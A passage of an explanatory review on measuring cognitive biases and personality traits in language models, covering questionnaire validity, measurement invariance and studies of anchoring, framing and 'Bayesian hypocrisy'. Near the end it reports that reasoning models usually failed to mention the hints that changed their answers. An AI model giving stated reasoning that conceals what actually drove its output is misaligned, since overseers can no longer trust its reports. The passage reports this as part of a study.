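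People who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on dark traits, with correlations from −.33 to −.57. For GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +.4, the opposite direction. For the older GPT-4 version they were about −.2, weaker than in people but in the same direction, so a researcher who looked only at total scores could have mistaken them for evidence of validity.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires don't measure the same traits in these models as in people, and that the models may not have those traits at all. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is harder to draw from repeated responses by one model, which are more like one person answering 401 times than 401 people answering once. One person's answers might vary with mood or attention and show no personality factors, even though she has a personality. The researchers acknowledge this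 problem but reply that honesty and dark traits should still correlate in the usual direction. They might not, because a relation that holds across people can be absent or reversed within one person over time.

### A favorable result

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, reached a much more positive conclusion about four older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their 13-statement questionnaire covered how useful Amazon's product recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent will buy from Amazon again. Three of the four models met the usual standards for agreement between similar statements, and all four met the standard for separating the three topics.

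The models' high consistency is less impressive given how the researchers created variation. They began each of 500 runs by choosing a statement and an answer at random. The model then answered the remaining statements one by one with all the earlier answers in view. If the random start was "strongly agree" with "I will purchase products from Amazon next time I need them", a sensible continuation also agrees with "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon". The consistency shows that the models recognized which statements belong together, but not that they had an attitude toward Amazon before the researchers supplied one.

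The models also differed from the 248 people in the study. The table shows how strongly each belief predicted the intention to buy when both beliefs were taken into account.

| | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| People | .22 | .65 |
| GPT-3.5 | .39 | .11 |
| GPT-4o | .46 | .30 |
| Llama 2 | .30 | .21 |
| Llama 3 | .46 | .19 |

Li and colleagues count this as agreement with people because all the values are positive and statistically significant. But ease of use mattered most to people, while usefulness mattered most in all four models. The results fit their broader claim that models can reason about human psychology better than they fit a claim about shared traits.

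### Measurement invariance

Even if models and people had the same factors, their scores might not be comparable. Suppose that each score depends on a trait in this way:

score = ν + λ × trait + error

Here λ is how strongly the trait affects the score, and ν is the score of someone with none of the trait. Measurement invariance means that the same traits underlie the same items in both groups, and that λ and ν are each the same across groups. If the grouping of items and λ match but ν does not, researchers can compare relations between traits across the groups, but not the groups' average trait levels.

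Suppose a person and a model have the same susceptibility to anchoring, 0.5, and λ is 0.6 for both on a task. If ν is 0.1 for the person and 0.3 for the model, they score 0.4 and 0.6. The model looks more anchored only because its ν is higher on this task. It may, for example, treat numbers in a prompt as hints more often than people do. On another task where ν is also the same for both, the gap would vanish. A gap that changes between tasks in this way suggests that the scores aren't comparable.

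Peereboom and colleagues could not run an invariance test because the expected factors did not fit every group, which the test requires. Li and colleagues reported separate analyses for people and models but no invariance test, so their matching reliability figures don't justify comparing the two groups' average scores.

### What two frameworks demand

Lin's "dual-validity" framework combines the study of what a score means with the study of what an experiment can show about causes. Under this framework, more ambitious claims require more evidence.

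| Claim | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a useful tool | It can find anchors in negotiation transcripts | Accuracy and consistency on that task |
| The model has a behavioral pattern | It is prone to anchoring | Consistent scores, a sensible structure and the expected relations with other measures |
| The model can simulate people | Its estimates shift as people's do | A match with human data that survives changes of prompt, task and comparison group |
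| The model explains human thinking | It anchors for the same reason people do | Evidence about the processes behind the answers |

Lin also warns that a high alpha can be misleading. Assistant training may push all answers toward what sounds desirable, so that answers to items about different traits correlate and the items seem to measure a single trait.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin turns the framework into a six-stage workflow, so the framework and the workflow are not independent opinions. Researchers state the claim, validate the measure, design the experiment, run and document it, analyze the data, and report the result within its limits. They must validate the measure before using it in an experiment, which for a claim about a model's behavioral pattern includes checking that equivalent wordings give consistent results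 and that the measure is distinct from others. Before comparing a model's average with people's, they must also show that ν is equal in both or, for rating scales, that the corresponding property holds. If a measure fails, they should rename or redefine what it measures, so "anchoring bias" might become "a shift toward numbers in the prompt".

These demands are reasonable for a claim that some models are more biased than others, but they fit less well with a claim that one model has a stable tendency. If every model moved 40% of the way toward the anchor on every task, the tendency would be perfectly stable, but alpha would be useless because scores would not differ between models. Classic anchoring tasks would fail the consistency test in people too. For a single model, the better evidence is an effect of similar size across many tasks and wordings, compared with control tasks that should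 not produce it.

### Few models and many relatives

Most of these tests need a large sample of respondents, and there aren't many independent models.

If 20 independent models took two anchoring tasks and the scores correlated .50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .07 to .77. If the 20 models came from four developers, as in the earlier example, they would provide only about as much information as seven independent models. The interval would then run from about −.4 to .9, which rules out very little. Factor analysis and invariance tests usually need far more respondents than estimating a single correlation does.

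Testing related models can also make scores on different tasks agree when there is no underlying trait. Suppose one developer trains its models to stick closely to the text of the prompt and another trains its models to question it. The first developer's models might score high on any task with a number or a suggestion in the prompt, while the second developer's models score low. Across both families, the tasks would correlate strongly, even if they were unrelated within each family. The workflow therefore has researchers report how many families they tested and how similar the scores are within each. It also includes a warning that the usual statistical corrections are unreliable with only a few families.

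Researchers could avoid part of this problem by training many versions of an open model on different data or with different feedback. If training that reduced anchoring on one task also reduced it on a very different task, without changing the model's knowledge or its general willingness to follow instructions, that would be better evidence of a common tendency than a correlation across 20 commercial models.

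## Whether the same behaviour comes from the same process

A model that anchors across many tasks and wordings has a stable tendency to anchor, but the process behind it may differ from the one in people. For example, most people switch to the gamble when the disease problem describes the outcomes as deaths, and a model could do the same for at least four reasons.

| Cause | How it produces the pattern | What should change the pattern |
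|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | People's writing about gains and losses tends to continue this way | Different training text |
| Assistant training | Raters preferred answers that fit each description | Different feedback |
| A sensible reading of limited information | "200 people will be saved" may mean at least 200 | Adding that the other 400 will die |
| A computation like the human one | The model weighs losses from a reference point more than gains | Moving the reference point |

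These causes can overlap. A network might learn to weigh losses as people do because that helps it predict what people write. The last column is therefore the most useful, because it lists changes an experimenter can make.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the right form. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float in mid-air than at objects that rest on a surface, which suggests they do know something about it. Other failures reflect a lack of competence. Chimpanzees' inability to speak may be due only to their vocal tracts, but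 a chimpanzee raised with sign language never learned its grammar either.

Firestone recommends giving people and machines similar constraints before comparing them. For example, image-recognition software that had to choose from a fixed list of labels had labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. This seemed very unlike human vision, but when people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the software more often than chance would predict.

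In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models. They describe an experiment in which models did worse at judging grammar when asked which of two sentences was better than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence, because answering the question was an additional task. They also warn against dismissing a model's ability because it works differently from people's, since a network that adds numbers by an unusual but general method, for example, can still add.

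In a bias experiment, the expected human response is an error, so a model can be misjudged in two unusual ways. A model that answers at random in both conditions shows no bias, but only because it can't do the task. A model that repeats a number from the prompt, or reproduces the known result of an experiment it recognizes, shows the bias without having the tendency the experiment is meant to detect.

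### Before and after assistant training

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of GPT-3, Mistral and T5 before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. It tested for three biases. In the decoy effect, a phone becomes more attractive when a similar but clearly worse one is added to the choices. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a gamble with a higher average payoff, and belief bias is accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable.

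The biases were generally stronger after tuning. Part of the difference could come from the measurement, because the researchers read the tuned models' written answers but compared the untuned models' probabilities for a list of possible answers.

In the later study *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tried to separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. They started with two models that tuning had affected differently. A positive score means a shift in the human direction.

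| Bias | OLMo, before | OLMo, after | T5, before | T5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The researchers then tuned each model on the other's instruction data as well as its own, three times each, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly groups separate, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03, and random grouping 0.01. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned showed the same pattern.

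The study is good evidence that instruction data alone doesn't determine a model's biases, but weaker evidence that pretraining had already "planted" them, because the untuned models in the table showed almost none. Those models may have scored near zero because they handled the questions badly, or tuning may have created biases that depended on the pretrained model. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size as well as training text. Even a bias that does come from pretraining could be either an imitation of human text or a human-like computation.

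### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) found that different biases change in opposite directions as models advance. They gave classic questions to 12 models from four developers, all now old. One pair of questions concerned preferences. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, she receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same, but most people take the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

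Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about beliefs, the trend was toward correct answers rather than typical human ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback made the models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. But training on the published questions could have produced both trends. Textbooks give the correct answer to a question about probability, but they mostly report what people choose when the question is a choice between gambles. A model that had learned more of this literature would look more rational on beliefs and more human on preferences.

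Recall is a less likely explanation for another result from Bini and colleagues. When models forecast a random series, the smaller ones overestimated how long its ups and downs would last, as people do, while the larger ones were nearly correct. They also found that telling a model to decide as a rational investor who uses expected utility made its answers to both kinds of question more rational. Some human-like answers were therefore defaults that one instruction could change, and they don't show that the model was unable to work out the rational choice.

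### More reasoning, same bias

Dual-process theories attribute many human biases to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower deliberation can override. If a reasoning model's written steps work like deliberation, writing more of them should reduce bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models released in 2025 or later, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The test used 30 of Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, five for each of six biases.

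Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning and recorded how many the models used. At the highest limit, Claude averaged only 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 averaged about 118 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 often exceeded the lowest one. Reporting only the limits would have suggested differences in reasoning that mostly didn't exist.

The score was the shift caused by the bias trigger, as a share of the answer scale. The size of the shift, regardless of direction, was on average 0.03 greater in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). No model's shift reliably shrank as the model reasoned more.

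Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, with an average of +0.16 and a positive score in all seven models. Framing averaged −0.34, a clear reversal. Loss aversion averaged −0.59, but the five scenarios differed so much that the interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03. The lower framing rate that Knipper and colleagues found in a reasoning model could also reflect a reversal, since they counted only answers that matched the bias.

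These results are evidence against treating a model's reasoning as equivalent to human deliberation, at least for the few thousand tokens these models used. But effort doesn't reliably reduce anchoring in people either, so the results don't show that models and people anchor for different reasons. If a model treats the anchor as evidence about the answer, further reasoning may not lead it to discount the anchor.

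The reversed framing effect is harder to reconcile with a human-like process. No people answered the scenarios in this study, so "reversed" means opposite to what theory predicts for people. Kraishan hypothesises that training models to sound rational may have overcorrected some biases. Researchers cannot rely on the model's stated reasoning to find the cause, because in work by Chen and colleagues that Kraishan cites, reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had changed their answers.

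### Thorstad's defense of the models

Some shifts may not be errors. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that researchers usually define a bias as a departure from rational judgment, so to call a model biased, they must show that its answer would be irrational if a person gave it. Philosophers and psychologists have defended many supposed human biases as reasonable, and Thorstad argues that these defenses work at least as well for models. He applies them to three cases.

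In Wason's card task, four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the rule is that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. To test the rule, one should turn the ace and the seven, but fewer than 10% of people do so, and many turn the ace and the two. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, also tended to choose the two.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended this choice in 1994 as a good way to find out whether aces and twos go together. Suppose one card in ten has an ace and one in ten has a two. If the rule holds, every two has an ace behind it. If aces and twos are unrelated, only 10% of twos do. For sevens, the figures are 0% and 10%, so turning the two is much more informative than turning the seven.

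This defense shows that the choice can be rational, but not that Chinchilla made it for that reason. A model that just picks the cards named in the rule would also choose the ace and the two. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by making aces and twos common. The seven then becomes more informative, so a model that picks the most informative cards should choose it more often, while a model that matches words should not.

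Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five interaction categories. In the full data, 85.2% of the pairs belonged to the no-interaction category. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and counted any departure from 20% per category as availability bias. Thorstad replies that a rational judge with no other information would rely on how common each category was in training. This is his strongest case, because the 20% standard would require the model to ignore what it had learned.

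However, he also writes that the model answered "no interaction" more often as the training data grew, and the figures he reproduces don't show that. They imply that the model gave this answer 46% of the time after 10 training examples, 98% after 100, 60% after 1,000 and 72% after about 25,000. Using base rates is reasonable, but it doesn't explain these swings.

Jones and Steinhardt tested two code-writing models for anchoring by putting a tempting but wrong solution before a programming problem. The models then made more mistakes and often copied lines from the solution. Thorstad answers that the solution was relevant, that programmers rarely try to mislead such models, and that nobody showed that the models relied on the solution too much.

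The defense is only partly convincing here. The prompt also described what the program should do and gave examples of correct results, so it contained evidence against the wrong solution. Copying lowered accuracy in this test, though it may still be a good habit with ordinary prompts. Labeling the earlier code as faulty would help test the defense. If the models kept copying it, a presumption that the code was helpful could not explain why.

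Thorstad also supports Dasgupta and colleagues' argument that if very different systems show the same apparent bias, it is more likely to be a sensible response to the problem than a mistake they happen to share. The argument would be persuasive if models had developed independently of people, but they learned from human text and could have picked up human mistakes from it.

Thorstad doesn't reject every claim of bias. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, he accepted that one study had good evidence of framing effects in language models, and he called those effects undesirable.

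### What "bias" commits a researcher to

In the behavioural sense, "bias" means only that something irrelevant systematically changes the answers. Kraishan uses the word this way and makes no claim about why the answers change. This definition is enough for many practical purposes. For example, a company that uses a model to propose budgets can measure how far an irrelevant number shifts the proposals and correct for it.

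Under a cognitive interpretation, the shift comes from a process like the one in people. If so, researchers can predict what will happen in untested situations, for example that whatever reduces the bias in people will also reduce it in the model. But this interpretation requires evidence that the same changes strengthen and weaken the effect in both people and the model.

Similar error rates don't show that models and people use the same process. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found that models' wrong answers often differed from the typical human ones and came from miscalculations or false facts. Calling models next-token predictors isn't enough to reject a cognitive explanation of their behaviour either, because next-token prediction is the task they learned to do, and many different computations could accomplish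 it. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that such dismissals need further justification.

### A test case: "Bayesian hypocrisy"

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports five experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 48 conditions and over 5,000 trials. The experiments repeated a 2019 study in which people used gender to estimate someone's occupation, then condemned another person for doing the same.

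In the main experiment, each model read about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated which was which. It estimated again after reading that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, it read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery. It then rated "Person X", who said the man was more likely to be a doctor, on four seven-point scales, including fairness and intelligence. The median ratings were 3 to 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude.

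Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemned someone for reasoning as they had just done themselves. Bayes' rule shows why this doesn't follow. Let p be the probability that a person is a doctor before anyone mentions surgery, d the share of doctors who perform surgery, and n the share of nurses who do. Then

P(doctor, given surgery) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × n]

In a separate experiment about a doctor and a nurse, the models estimated n at exactly 0% in at least 99% of trials. The formula then gives 100% for both the man and the woman, so Person X is wrong by the models' own estimates. In a pilot study with the same question about surgery, both models answered "equally likely" every time.

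People tended to think that some nurses perform surgery. Suppose that 40% of doctors and 2% of nurses do, and that, before we know that either performed surgery, the man has a 70% chance of being a doctor and the woman 30%. Once we know that both performed surgery, those chances rise to 98% and 90%, so Person X is right that the man is more likely to be a doctor. Yet 93% of the people in the original study also answered "equally likely". Their answers therefore conflict with their own estimates in a way that the models' answers don't.

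The models used gender before they knew who had performed surgery. GPT-4o's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was about 73%, and Claude's was about 67%. Person X, however, used gender after learning that both people had performed surgery. Some inconsistency may remain, because the models' later estimates were sometimes below 100%. But when Claude had to give its figures for doctors and nurses first, all 210 of its later estimates were 100%.

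The design does support a conclusion about behavior. Both models judged Person X more harshly than people did. When told that it had money to share, Claude also gave in line with its judgment, with nothing for a Person X who favored the man and 15 cents for one who said "equally likely". GPT-4o gave about the same to both.

The evidence for a human-like process is weak. People condemned Person X less when the question was about butchers, firefighters or construction workers, but the models' ratings stayed just as harsh. The models' ratings also depended on whether the man or the woman came first in the text, while people's ratings did not.

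The construction workers would make a better test of hypocrisy, because plenty of people in other jobs pour concrete. A researcher could tell a model that a man and a woman have both poured concrete, and ask how likely each is to be a construction worker. The model would contradict itself if it answered 80% for the man and 50% for the woman, then rated Person X as inaccurate for saying that the man is more likely. To show that this contradiction has the same source as it does in people, the researcher would still have to find that the model's condemnation weakens for the same occupations as people's does.
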